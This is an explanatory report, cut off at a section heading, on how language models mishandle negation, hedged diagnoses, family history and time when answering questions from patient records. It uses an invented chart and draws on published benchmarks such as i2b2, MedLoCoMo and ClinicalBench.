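# Errors of time and negation when language models answer questions from patient records

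## How patient records say that a condition is present, absent, past or possible

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's care. It contains free-text notes by doctors, nurses and therapists, and coded tables of diagnoses, medications and laboratory results. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used a certified EHR system by 2021. Clinicians and researchers now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to answer questions from these records, such as whether a woman has diabetes, which drugs she takes, or whether anyone has ruled out pneumonia.

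Many of the answers depend less on finding the name of a disease than on the words around it. A record may mention pneumonia because the patient has it, had it ten years ago, had a scan that excluded it, or had a doctor who briefly considered it. A model makes an error of negation when it reports an excluded condition as present, or the reverse, and an error of time when it reports a past state as current. Both concern what researchers call assertion status, which is whether a condition mentioned in a note is recorded as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, historical, or belonging to a relative.

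### Notes, lists and copied text

The coded entries in a record come from different sources, although they look tidier than the notes. A problem list contains the conditions that clinicians are watching or treating, and each item stays on it until somebody removes it. Billing diagnoses are recorded so that the hospital gets paid. Emory's *Condition Occurrence*, a guide to one table of a common research format, explains that the table holds billing diagnoses, problem-list entries and discharge diagnoses, each as a single dated row.

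Much of the text in clinical notes is copied from earlier notes. Most EHR software expects a new document for every encounter and a separate one from every author, so clinicians don't go back to amend earlier notes. Instead, they copy anything that should stay visible into the newest one. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured duplication in all 104 million notes that the Penn Medicine health system produced from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicate if it fell inside a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. Of nearly 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author. The method misses paraphrase, so it probably undercounts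 duplication, but shared templates inflate the figure for copying between authors. Steinkamp and colleagues consider copying a rational response to badly designed software, but warn that a copied error can spread through a record until there are too many copies to correct.

It is harder to establish how often the copied text is wrong. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, checked the copied parts of 173 notes by resident doctors in one intensive care unit against orders, results and medication records. They found at least one error in 149 of the notes (86%). Most of the 521 errors were omissions. Only 58, about one for every three notes, were temporal errors, meaning statements that no longer described the patient. For example, one note described a blood oxygen measure as improving and the team as stopping dobutamine,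 a drug that supports the heart, but the measure had fallen and the team had restarted the drug since that sentence was first written. Temporal errors were the only type that became more frequent as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). The reviewer checked only copied text, so the study cannot show whether typed text has fewer errors. An inpatient audit cited in *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) found documentation errors in 58% of the notes that contained copied content.

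Data is also copied from the tables into the notes. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* describes how a new note often combines pieces of older notes with newly imported structured data, such as the medication list. One outdated entry can therefore appear as prose in many places. Software that drafts a note from the recorded conversation may reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted emergency notes, but the study did not check whether those notes were accurate.

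### A short invented chart

The chart below is for an invented 61-year-old woman. Temporality is whether a statement concerns the past, the present or the future. The table uses "current" for the present to avoid confusion with the assertion status "present". The experiencer is the person a condition belongs to.

| Line | Date written | Document | Text | Assertion status | Temporality | Experiencer |
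|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March 2025 | Clinic note | Type 2 diabetes, on metformin. | Present | Current | Patient |
| 2 | 4 March 2025 | Clinic note | Mother had breast cancer at 52. | Belonging to a relative | Past | Mother |
| 3 | 10 September 2025 | Emergency note | History of heart failure. | Historical | Past | Patient |
| 4 | 10 September 2025 | Emergency note | Possible pneumonia, chest CT ordered. | Possible | Current | Patient |
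| 5 | 11 September 2025 | CT report | No evidence of pneumonia. | Absent | Current | Patient |
| 6 | 12 September 2025 | Discharge summary | Type 2 diabetes, on metformin. | Present | Current | Patient |
| 7 | 2 October 2025 | Clinic note | Metformin stopped 10 September because of kidney function. | Historical (metformin) | Past | Patient |

The labels describe what the author wrote, which does not always match the patient's state. The doctor who wrote the discharge summary copied line 6 from line 1. Its labels, "present" and "current", are correct for diabetes, but the patient had stopped taking metformin two days earlier. Pneumonia has two different labels, and both were correct when the doctors wrote those lines. To know whether the woman has pneumonia, a reader must put lines 4 and 5 in order and see that the scan resolved the emergency doctor's question.

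Line 3 is the least certain. "History of" may introduce a condition that ended long ago, such as a childhood pneumonia, or a chronic disease that the patient still has. Heart failure is usually chronic. Even formal labeling schemes use one label for both. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) instructs annotators to tag "longstanding urinary incontinence" as "History of" because the note mentions it as background and not as the reason for the admission. Under that rule, the tag separates background from the reason for the current visit, and the patient may still have a condition tagged this way.

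### From trigger phrases to assertion classes

The labels in the chart come from some twenty-five years of work on programs that read clinical notes. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) describes NegEx, an early and influential program built to decide whether a note affirms or denies a finding. NegEx first marks every disease or finding in a sentence with a code from a medical vocabulary. It then looks for trigger phrases such as "no", "without" or "denied", and treats a marked term as negated if no more than five words separate it from a trigger on either side. A separate list holds phrases that only look like negations, such as "not ruled out" and "gram-negative", which describes a type of bacterium.

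NegEx was tested on 1,000 sentences from intensive care discharge summaries, with physicians' judgments as the standard. It found 77.8% of the terms that the physicians had marked as absent, and the physicians agreed with 84.5% of its negations. An older program that negated every term from the trigger to the end of the sentence found more of the absent terms (88.3%), but the physicians agreed with only 68.4% of its negations. Three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of the negations that NegEx got right.

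Most of the difficulty is in deciding which words a negation applies to, known as its scope. Chapman and colleagues give the sentence "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", in which "no" applies to the infiltrates but not to the sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat). Only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia", so the five-word rule, taken literally, would negate both findings.

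NegEx would handle line 5 of the invented chart well and line 4 badly. "Possible" is not a negation, and the scoring grouped together everything other than "absent", so it treated a suspected pneumonia the same as a confirmed one. The scheme also had no category for past conditions. The physicians judged whether a finding was present or absent at the current visit, and used their best judgment for cases that did not fit, such as findings absent in the patient's past history.

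*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to those cases, and a fuller version followed in 2009. ConText gives every condition three properties: whether the note negates it, whether it is recent, historical or hypothetical, and whether it belongs to the patient or somebody else. *ContextD*, which describes an adaptation to Dutch, has the clearest short account of the mechanism. By default, a condition is recent, not negated, and the patient's own. A trigger changes the value of a property for any condition within its scope. By default, the scope runs to the end of the sentence if the trigger comes before the condition ("no signs of") and back to the beginning if it comes after ("is ruled out"). Termination terms cut the scope short, so in "no fever but a persistent cough", the word "but" can stop the negation before it reaches the cough.

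When a sentence contains no trigger, ConText labels the condition as real, recent and the patient's. "History of" in line 3 and "Mother" in line 2 would correct these defaults, but nothing in line 6 could, because a copied sentence has the same words as a fresh one. ConText also works one sentence at a time, so it doesn't connect the suspicion in line 4 with the scan in line 5. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) nevertheless calls ConText widely adopted and says there is no clear evidence that statistical methods do better. Kocaman and colleagues, who work for a company that sells clinical language software, disagree. In their comparison, which included NegEx, a language model they had trained for the task was the most accurate system.

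The usual list of classes comes from the 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, a competition in which research teams ran their programs on the same set of hospital notes. The programs had to give each medical problem one of six labels. The examples and counts here are from Kocaman and colleagues.

| Class | Example from the notes | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "the patient became hypoxic" | 8,622 |
| Absent | "There was no evidence of diarrhea" | 2,594 |
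| Possible | "likely embolic from carotid artery" | 652 |
| Hypothetical | a painkiller prescribed "every four hours p.r.n. pain" | 445 |
| Conditional | "short of breath with one flight of stairs" | 148 |
| Associated with someone else | "Mother suffer MI in her 50's" | 131 |

"MI" means a heart attack, and "p.r.n." means "as needed", so the prescription mentions a pain that the patient may never have. Most mentions are "present", so a program that gave every mention that label would be right 68% of the time. A program that failed on every conditional and every family mention would lose only about two percentage points of overall accuracy. Some classes are also hard to tell apart. Kocaman and colleagues left "conditional" out when they trained their language model because they found it too hard to distinguish from "hypothetical".

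None of the six classes covers a condition that is over, so a labeler who uses only those six must put line 3 in one of them, most likely "present". *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), a test of question answering over hospital records, therefore uses seven labels, with separate ones for the patient's own past conditions and for family history. The chart uses the same seven.

### When a fact held and when somebody wrote it down

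A label such as "historical" shows that a condition is in the past but not when it ended. To show that, a record needs both a valid time, when the fact was true of the patient, and a record time, when somebody wrote it down. Database specialists call record time "transaction time".

The valid time and record time differ in the metformin lines. The patient stopped taking the drug on 10 September, which is the valid time of the change. The record time is 2 October, when the clinic doctor wrote line 7. For the three weeks in between, the record still listed her as taking metformin. The newest line about the drug in that period, line 6, was already false when it was written, two days after she stopped.

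If somebody asks on 20 September whether the patient takes metformin, the only answer the record supports is yes. That answer is wrong, but the reader has not misread the record. By 3 October the record includes line 7, and the right answer to the same question is no. Questions about the past are easier to get wrong. If somebody asks whether she was taking metformin on 11 September, a search for the last note written before that date finds line 1, which gives the wrong answer. The right answer is in a note written three weeks later. But if the question is what the hospital had on file when it discharged her, as it might be in an inquiry into a medication error, record time matters and line 6 is the correct evidence.

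### What coded formats keep

Hospitals exchange and pool their data in standard formats, which differ in how much of this information they preserve. The OMOP common data model is a set of database tables in which researchers store records from many hospitals in the same form. Its specification, from the research network OHDSI, excludes diagnoses that a doctor is considering or has ruled out from the condition table. It also excludes family history and past diagnoses, which go into a general table of observations. Only the diabetes in the invented chart should reach the condition table. According to the specification, this separation is harder in practice because the source data do not always show that a code stood for a ruled-out diagnosis. If the emergency doctor entered a pneumonia code to justify the CT scan, the patient may well appear in the table as a pneumonia case.

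The scan result in line 5 has no row in that table. OMOP mostly represents the absence of an event by having no record of it during a period for which the database is supposed to be complete. The original sentence is kept in the table that stores the text of notes, and another table can hold terms that software has extracted from the notes. In that second table, the field term_exists shows whether the patient has the condition. According to UCLH's *NOTE NLP*, the guide that University College London Hospitals gives its database staff, the field is true if the patient "actually has or had" the condition and false if the note negates it or it concerns another person. The field therefore doesn't distinguish current conditions from past ones, or the patient's excluded pneumonia from the mother's cancer. A string of modifiers stored with it keeps some of this detail.

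OMOP usually stores a condition's start date but not its end date, because nobody knows the duration when the doctor enters the diagnosis, and patients who feel better stop coming. A derived table estimates end dates by joining repeated entries into eras and closing an era when 30 days pass without a new entry. This rule suits a chest infection, but it would make the invented patient's diabetes, coded in March and again in September, seem to end in spring and come back in autumn.

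FHIR, a standard for exchanging records between computer systems, records status in more detail. *Resource Condition*, the relevant part of the specification from the standards body HL7, gives each condition two status fields. The clinical status can be active, recurrence, relapse, inactive, remission, resolved or unknown. The verification status, which records how certain it is that the patient has the condition, can be unconfirmed, provisional, differential (one of several candidate diagnoses), confirmed, refuted or entered in error. Other fields hold the dates of the condition's onset and abatement (valid time) and the date the entry was created (record time). HL7 chose the word "abatement" because some chronic conditions never really resolve.

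In FHIR, the pneumonia of lines 4 and 5 could be one entry whose verification status changed from provisional to refuted. For the heart failure, somebody would have to choose between active, remission and resolved, a choice the emergency doctor did not have to make when writing "history of". Since its fifth release, FHIR has required a clinical status, but it accepts "unknown" as a value, and the verification status is still optional. HL7 also cautions that an entry stands for one instance of a condition, so refuting one wound does not mean the patient has no others. A problem list can also include relatives' conditions. FHIR has a separate place for family history, but HL7's examples of possible problem list items include a family history of cardiovascular disease.

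Converting data from FHIR to OMOP can also lose clinical content. HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a guide to the conversion, states that FHIR can express content that OMOP cannot, and that those who convert the data should document what they lose.

### How the record reaches a language model

A language model has no information about a particular patient until someone puts all or part of the record into its prompt. The simplest way is full-context prompting, which gives the model all of the notes, or as many as fit. This is feasible for most patients. In the Penn Medicine data, the median record had 4,285 words, and the longest had 6.6 million.

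The main alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the notes into chunks, often of 128 to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and indexes them. For each question, a search step picks the few chunks that seem most relevant, and the model answers from those. Sparse retrieval ranks chunks by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight; BM25 and TF-IDF are the standard formulas. Dense retrieval uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A dense search for "heart failure" can therefore find a note that mentions only "cardiomyopathy".

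A knowledge graph replaces passages with facts. Each fact links two items, such as a patient and diabetes, through a relation such as "has condition". Builders can attach an assertion status and dates to each link. If they leave these off, "has condition: pneumonia" may be all that remains of line 4. The designs can also be combined, and Stinard tests most of them on the same questions.

A status error can arise in three places. The first is the record itself. On 20 September, every design described here would report that the patient takes metformin, even with a flawless model, because the error is already in the chart. The second is the search step. Lines 4 and 5 are both about pneumonia, but search systems give little weight to negating words, so the software may retrieve the suspicion and leave out the scan. The third is the model's reading, since a model given both lines can still answer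 that the patient has pneumonia. A wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, so to find the source, researchers have to check the chart against what really happened to the patient, and then ask the same model the same question with different parts of the chart in the prompt.

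## Negated, unmentioned and merely possible conditions

A model can answer wrongly even when the search step has found every relevant sentence in the record, because it still has to work out what those sentences establish. If the question is whether a patient has pneumonia, the notes may contain a denial, an unresolved suspicion, a suspicion that a scan later ruled out, or no mention of pneumonia. Only the denial and the ruled-out suspicion justify a plain "no".

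### Denied, unmentioned, suspected and ruled out

"Denies chest pain" records what a patient told a doctor on one day. Doctors note the absence of an expected symptom, called a pertinent negative, because it can count against a diagnosis. The line supports the answer "no", though it relies on the patient's word. "No evidence of pneumonia" in a CT report also supports a "no", but how strongly depends on the quality of the scan.

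If no note mentions chest pain, the patient may have had none, or may have had it and told nobody, or the doctor may have asked and not written down the answer. A model asked about chest pain should answer that the notes don't mention it. A missing mention is better evidence of absence for some facts than for others. If a complete medication list does not include insulin, the patient probably does not take it. But no doctor lists every symptom that a patient lacks, so we can't similarly infer that the patient had no chest pain.

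"Possible pneumonia" and "concerning for pneumonia" mean that a doctor suspects the disease but has neither confirmed it nor ruled it out. A useful answer states this uncertainty and names the test that should resolve it, if the notes mention one.

Ruled-out conditions are harder to interpret because their records can look much like those of a real disease. The doctor describes the symptoms that raised the suspicion, names the disease several times and orders tests, while the exclusion may take up half a line in another document. In the invented chart, the best answer about pneumonia is that the emergency doctor suspected it on 10 September and a CT scan the next day found no evidence of it. A bare "no" would be correct but wouldn't explain why the chart mentions pneumonia.

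Small differences in wording separate these cases, as the invented examples below show.

| Wording in the notes | What it supports | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "Denies chest pain" | Absent, by the patient's account that day | Present |
| No mention of chest pain | Nothing either way | Absent |
| "Concerning for pneumonia" | Suspected | Confirmed |
| "Pneumonia ruled out" | Absent after investigation | Present, or still suspected |
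| "Rule out pneumonia" | Under investigation | Absent |
| "No change in the pneumonia" | Present | Absent |
| "Cannot exclude pneumonia" | Possible | Absent |
| "Pneumonia, likely from aspiration" | Present, cause uncertain | Possible |

In "no change in the pneumonia", "no" applies to the change, and the phrase makes sense only if the patient has pneumonia. Three words separate "no" from "pneumonia", so NegEx's five-word rule would mark the pneumonia as absent unless "no change" were on its list of exceptions.

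Although "cannot exclude" contains two negatives, it means that a condition is possible, not that it is confirmed. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) gives an example from a scan for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung: "no large central filling defect is seen, but pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded". A filling defect is the gap that a clot leaves in the contrast dye. The radiologist saw no large central clot but could not tell whether there were other clots, because the dye was badly timed. An answer that included only the first half of the quoted sentence would be falsely reassuring.

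Du and colleagues collected 91 phrases of this kind, with advice from a linguist and a clinician, and sorted them into five levels: certainly absent, probably present, possibly present, indeterminate, and "non-asserted", which covers conditions that a note names only as something to check. "Ruled out" counts as certainly absent and "rule out" as non-asserted, although doctors abbreviate both as "r/o". "Concerning for" counts as probably present, while "concern for" is non-asserted. Not every doctor would classify these phrases this way, so a model has to infer which convention the doctor who wrote a note followed.

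### How accurately models assign the labels

Kocaman and colleagues compared systems on the test notes of the i2b2 challenge. Annotators had marked the medical problems in these notes, so the systems only had to choose each one's label. The table shows four of the systems. Llama 3.1 8B is an open model from Meta, which the team trained further (fine-tuned) on the challenge's training notes. The BioBERT classifier is a much smaller network, built on a language model trained on biomedical text and then trained for the same task. The team gave GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, a written prompt. Comprehend Medical is a commercial service from Amazon. Each figure is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a system misses cases of a class or applies its label wrongly.

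| Class | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | BioBERT classifier | GPT-4o | Comprehend Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
| Absent | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.891 | 0.788 |
| Possible | 0.759 | 0.787 | 0.692 | 0.659 |
| Hypothetical | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.677 | 0.617 |
| Conditional | No score | 0.590 | No score | No score |
| Associated with someone else | 0.943 | 0.913 | 0.805 | 0.737 |
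| Average, weighted by mentions | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.901 | 0.839 |

All four systems did much worse on "possible" than on "absent". Even the BioBERT classifier, which was trained on the challenge's own notes, scored only 0.787 on "possible", the best result in the comparison. GPT-4o did worst on "hypothetical". On "absent" it scored slightly below NegEx (0.891 against 0.897), but the comparison favors NegEx, which matched only 1,978 of the 2,594 absent terms and appears to have no score for the rest.

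Kocaman and colleagues present the Llama model as the most accurate, but its average covers fewer mentions than BioBERT's. According to the methods section, the team left out the conditional class for the Llama model, but according to the table's caption, they merged it with "hypothetical" for both language models. The counts fit the methods section, because each language model has 12,444 scored mentions, 148 fewer than BioBERT, and the test set contains 148 conditional mentions. Without those mentions, BioBERT's average rises to about 0.962, the same as Llama's. BioBERT also needed far less computation, taking 5 seconds per 100 mentions on an ordinary processor, while the Llama model took 294 seconds on a graphics processor.

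The comparison probably understates GPT-4o's ability. The i2b2 terms of use forbid sending the notes to outside services, so the team replaced personal details and medical terms before passing the text to GPT-4o. The trained systems had also learned the annotators' habits from the training notes. The team works for the company that sells software built on those systems.

Newer models have succeeded GPT-4o, and a better prompt might have helped even that model. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 language models on 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages. Adding five worked examples to the prompt improved the results of 91 models and raised GPT-4o's average from 44.2 to 52.6 out of 100. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only 11 models. The average covers tasks from triage to billing codes, so it can't be used as an error rate for negation or doubt, but the improvement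 suggests that GPT-4o's i2b2 scores understate what language models can do.

Labeling marked terms is also easier than answering questions. The Llama model did worse when the team gave it the whole document, so they cut the input to the marked problem and two sentences on either side. A model that answers questions from a chart has to find the relevant mentions itself, among many that concern other conditions.

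In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on 925 medical texts, 475 of which contained one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment. For each text, the model had to find the wrong sentence or report that there was none. They then sorted the mistakes of one model, GPT-4.1, by type.

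With ten randomly chosen examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 misjudged 305 texts. In 148 of them it picked the wrong sentence, usually one next to the right one. Another 82 were negation errors (8.9% of all the texts and 27% of the mistakes), including misreadings of phrases such as "no evidence of" that sometimes reversed the meaning. Replacing the random examples with ones from similar texts cut the mistakes to 274 and the negation errors to 72. Negation's share of the mistakes barely changed (26%), so the better examples reduced negation errors by about the same proportion as other errors.

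These figures show that a capable general model still makes mistakes with negation, but they do not give an error rate for negated statements, because the researchers did not count how many such statements the model read correctly. Nearly two-thirds of the texts were exam-style cases, which are tidier than real notes. The task is hard for people too. Two doctors who did it for an earlier study correctly judged whether a text contained an error 80% and 72% of the time, against 73% for GPT-4.1 and 74% for GPT-5 with the better examples. Nobody sorted the doctors' mistakes by type, so it is unclear whether they had the same trouble with negation.

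### When silence becomes a denial

A model can also add a denial that nobody made. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) describes how this happened in an experimental system for suggesting diagnoses. A language model summarizes the patient's history, then rewrites the summary under two headings, "Presence of" and "Denies". Software matches each entry to the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of symptoms and signs. It codes a finding as +1 if the patient has it, −1 if the patient denied it, and 0 if the history doesn't mention it.

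The case concerned a 64-year-old woman with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. She had breathlessness, fluid around both lungs, swollen lymph nodes in the chest and clumps of immune cells called granulomas. The model listed seven symptoms as denied: chest pain, cough, fever, coughing up blood, night sweats, palpitations and weight loss. The case report recorded a denial only of palpitations, and the model had inferred the other six. A doctor might well have recorded these six as pertinent negatives for such a patient, and the heading "Denies" can prompt a writer to list something under it.

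The invented denials lowered the score of the correct diagnosis, sarcoidosis. The system scores a disease by adding one point for each expected finding that the patient has, subtracting one for each that she has denied, and dividing the total by the number of findings in the disease's profile. Sarcoidosis scored −0.024 and ranked last by this measure. When a researcher removed the six false denials, its score rose to 0.073. Adding an enlarged spleen, which the software had missed, raised the score to 0.098 and moved sarcoidosis to first place.

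These scores fit a profile of 41 findings, since −1/41, 3/41 and 4/41 round to those values. On that reading, the patient had three of the expected findings, but four of the six invented denials counted against the diagnosis and outweighed them. If the model had left out the six symptoms, each would have counted as zero. The model had put sarcoidosis first in its own list of diagnoses, so the error arose in the next step, when the software treated the list of denials as data.

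This single case, from a small model (Qwen3.5-9B, compressed to run on an ordinary computer), shows how the error arises but not how often. Singh also found the reverse error in 26 of the cases he examined, where the matching software turned a denied symptom into a positive finding. A denial of hemoptysis (coughing up blood) became hemoptysis, and a denial of pain became "pain insensitivity", a rare disorder. A three-value coding scheme can distinguish "denied" from "unrecorded" only if earlier steps have not already confused them.

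A larger benchmark, *MedLoCoMo* (2026), tested whether models say when an answer is missing. It is built from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified hospital records from Boston. A language model turned each hospital stay of 100 patients into an invented conversation between doctor and patient. Each patient's conversations, in order, form one history, averaging about 74,500 tokens. Of the 17,892 questions, 5,964 have no answer in the history, and the only correct response to these is to decline. They are hard to spot because the model that wrote them kept the topic and form of an ordinary question and changed just enough that the history no longer supports an answer.

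| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.3% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 58.4% |
| Gemma3-27B | 53.0% | 33.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.7% | 18.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 64.6% | 25.1% |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.0% | 24.8% |

The share of unanswerable questions that models declined ranged from nine in ten for GPT-5.1 to none for Lingshu-32B, a model specialized for medicine. Medical training did not reliably help. MedGemma-27B, the medical version of Gemma3-27B, declined more often than the original but got fewer of the answerable questions right.

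A model that often declines to answer can still read records poorly. Qwen3.5-27B declined far more unanswerable questions than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, but on answerable questions whose evidence lay in several hospital stays, it was right only 31.3% of the time, against 44.6% for the smaller model. The scoring counts a refusal to answer such a question as an error, so excessive caution may explain part of that gap. Hospital staff would soon learn to ignore the reply "not in the record" if a model often gave it when the fact was there.

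The lowest scores may understate how often models declined to answer, because the scoring software accepts only a fixed set of phrasings, such as "cannot be determined" and "not mentioned", and could give no credit to a model that declined in other words. The benchmark also does not directly test whether models treat an unmentioned condition as absent. The instructions for its answerable questions rule out yes-or-no answers, and its unanswerable questions imitate the answerable ones. A failure is therefore usually an invented fact, such as a reason for a treatment that nobody gave. A model can go wrong more easily when a clinician asks "Did she have chest pain?", because "no" is a natural reply when the notes don't mention it.

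### Doubt that disappears and doubt that spreads

Summaries can drop hedges because they have to be shorter than the original, and a word like "possible" can seem dispensable. Du and colleagues measured this loss in 1,200 passages from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. Software marked 9,184 places where one of their 91 phrases applied to a condition. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then rewrote the passages, once as a short handover summary for another clinician and once in plain language for the patient.

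Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time. They turned about two in five of the marked expressions into definite statements, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". In a second version of the test, the models were instructed to preserve uncertain statements and not make them definite, but this did not fully prevent the distortion.

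Du and colleagues also asked the models directly how certain the phrases were. The models were moderately accurate and struggled most to tell neighboring levels apart, such as "probable" and "possible". That confusion could explain some of the shifts in the rewritten text, but it could hardly explain why models turned a hedge into a flat assertion, which is a larger change. A model can probably recognize a hedge when asked about it and still drop it when writing.

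Two of the authors checked 891 of the marked pairs behind these results and found 82% correct, with only moderate agreement between the two. Some apparent distortions may therefore be labeling mistakes, though errors on that scale could not explain a loss of more than half. The authors also favored passages with many levels of certainty, so the hedges are more varied than in ordinary notes. The labeling scheme has no level for "certainly present", so it cannot be used to measure how often a model adds doubt to a confirmed diagnosis.

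Omitting a hedge such as "possible" can change a patient's care. Du and colleagues point out that a possible diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment. The error is also hard to correct when a model answers later questions from a summary instead of the notes. If a summary of the invented chart lists "pneumonia, chest CT ordered", a model that reads only the summary cannot tell that the emergency doctor described the pneumonia as "possible".

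Models can also read too much into a hedge, usually by mistaking doubt about a condition's cause for doubt about the condition itself. The i2b2 notes include the sentence "Small stroke, nearly recovered, likely embolic from carotid artery". The patient certainly had a stroke, and "likely" applies only to the explanation that a clot traveled from an artery in the neck. A system that applied the doubt to the whole sentence would report a possible stroke, and a doctor who relied on that answer might repeat tests.

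Rules based on trigger phrases are prone to this mistake. In "possible aspiration as the cause of her pneumonia", the pneumonia is a fact and the aspiration (food or fluid entering the lungs) is a guess. But a rule whose scope runs from "possible" to the end of the sentence, as ConText's does by default, would mark both as possible. A language model has a better chance of getting this right because it can use the grammar and the word "her", but the i2b2 scores for "possible" suggest that it will not always do so.

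Stinard found a related fault in the rule-based classifier that labels conditions for ClinicalBench. Its 122 trigger patterns systematically labeled "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure), the wording of line 3 in the invented chart, as resolved, although doctors normally use the phrase for a chronic disease. As with a misplaced "likely", the program matched the phrase, but its rules led to the wrong conclusion about the disease. The benchmark's reference answers began as automatic labels and contained the same mistake, so a model that correctly reported current heart failure could be marked wrong.

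### Conditions that belong to relatives

Family history can cause a different kind of error, because the record mentions a disease that a relative has but the patient does not. In the i2b2 comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.805 on conditions associated with someone else, and the fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.943. The test set had only 131 such mentions, so a few errors can change these scores noticeably.

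Often only the heading shows who had a condition. A line such as "breast cancer at 52" describes the patient under "Past Medical History" and perhaps her mother under "Family History". Stinard found eight ClinicalBench questions whose reference answers gave the patient a disease that the notes listed under family history. Singh's matching software turned "no remarkable family history" into a genetic disease in the patient, hereditary fructose intolerance.

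## Current, resolved and changing conditions

A note can clearly describe a condition as current when it has since ended, making an answer based on the note wrong. These errors are harder to notice than a missed "no" because the sentence was usually true when it was written, and nothing in its wording shows that it is out of date.

### Five questions about time

Clinicians ask several kinds of question about time, and a line that is enough to answer one can be misleading for another. The table applies five such questions to the invented chart as of 3 October 2025, the day after the clinic doctor wrote line 7.

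| Question | Example | Answer | Lines needed | Lines that mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true now? | Does she take metformin? | No | 7 | 1, 6 |
| Was it ever true? | Has she ever taken metformin? | Yes | 1 | None |
| When did it start and stop? | When did she take metformin? | From 4 March 2025 or earlier until 10 September 2025 | 1, 7 | 6 |
| What came first? | Did she stop metformin before the CT report? | Yes, the day before | 5, 7 | 6 |
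| What changed? | What changed between the March and October visits? | She stopped metformin | 1, 7 | 3, 4, 6 |

Line 1 shows that the patient has taken metformin, but a model that relied on that line would be wrong about whether she takes it now. Software that kept only current facts would answer that question correctly but would lose the evidence that she ever took the drug.

The chart has an exact end date for the metformin but no start date. Line 1 shows only that she was already taking it on 4 March. If a model answers "since March 2025", it has mistaken the date of a note for the date of an event (record time for valid time). A model that answers "until October" makes the same mistake with line 7. This mistake can also put events in the wrong order, because the clinic doctor wrote about the stopped drug three weeks after the radiologist wrote the CT report.

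Questions about change are the hardest of the five because they require comparing two states of the patient, and a note rarely describes the whole state. Heart failure appears in the September notes but not in the March one, so a simple comparison would make it look new, although "history of" implies that she already had it. Diabetes is missing from line 7, so the same comparison would make it look resolved. For questions about the past, the system that Stinard built for ClinicalBench similarly labels a condition as resolved if it appears in an earlier admission but not in the latest. That is a reasonable guess for a chest infection but a poor one for diabetes, which a surgeon may not mention when writing up a broken wrist.

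### What "history of" means

The table's examples don't include heart failure because no line in the chart shows whether the patient still has it. "History of" can refer to an illness that is over or one that continues, and some conditions fall in between. For example, a patient with a history of stroke is no longer having the stroke, but may still have weakness from it and take drugs to prevent another.

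Written guidance can be just as ambiguous. *A SNOMED CT Mapping Guideline for the Local Terms* explains how to translate South Korean hospitals' own terms into a standard vocabulary. It places "past medical history of diabetes mellitus" in the past, but shortly afterwards states that a condition listed in the past-history section may be past or present. For diabetes, only the second reading makes medical sense.

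Software can take "history of" to mean that a condition is in the past, as Stinard's classifier did with "history of CHF". A program that answers from such labels would leave heart failure off a list of the patient's current conditions.

Rule-based programs also make the opposite mistake when they don't recognize any phrase that marks a condition as past. According to *ContextD*, the original ConText had very few phrases for recognizing past conditions, so the Dutch team added patterns to find such evidence before and after a term. *Developing a Natural Language Processing tool to identify perinatal self-harm* describes two phrases on which a similar program failed. The first, "2 x OD" (two overdoses), has no time marker. The second, "no current or past suicide attempts", was labeled as current by the program and as historical by the human annotators. Neither label fits, because the phrase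 covers both periods.

The right reading of "history of" depends on the disease, so adding more trigger phrases would not solve the problem. A language model has an advantage because it has learned that heart failure usually lasts and appendicitis does not. But some people recover from heart failure, for example when it followed a pregnancy or an infection of the heart, and a model that always reported it as current would be wrong about them.

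It is safer to look for other evidence in the record, such as a recent heart scan or a current prescription for a heart failure drug. The invented chart has neither, so the best answer is that the emergency doctor recorded a history of heart failure on 10 September and that the chart does not show whether it is still active.

### Stopped drugs and cured illnesses

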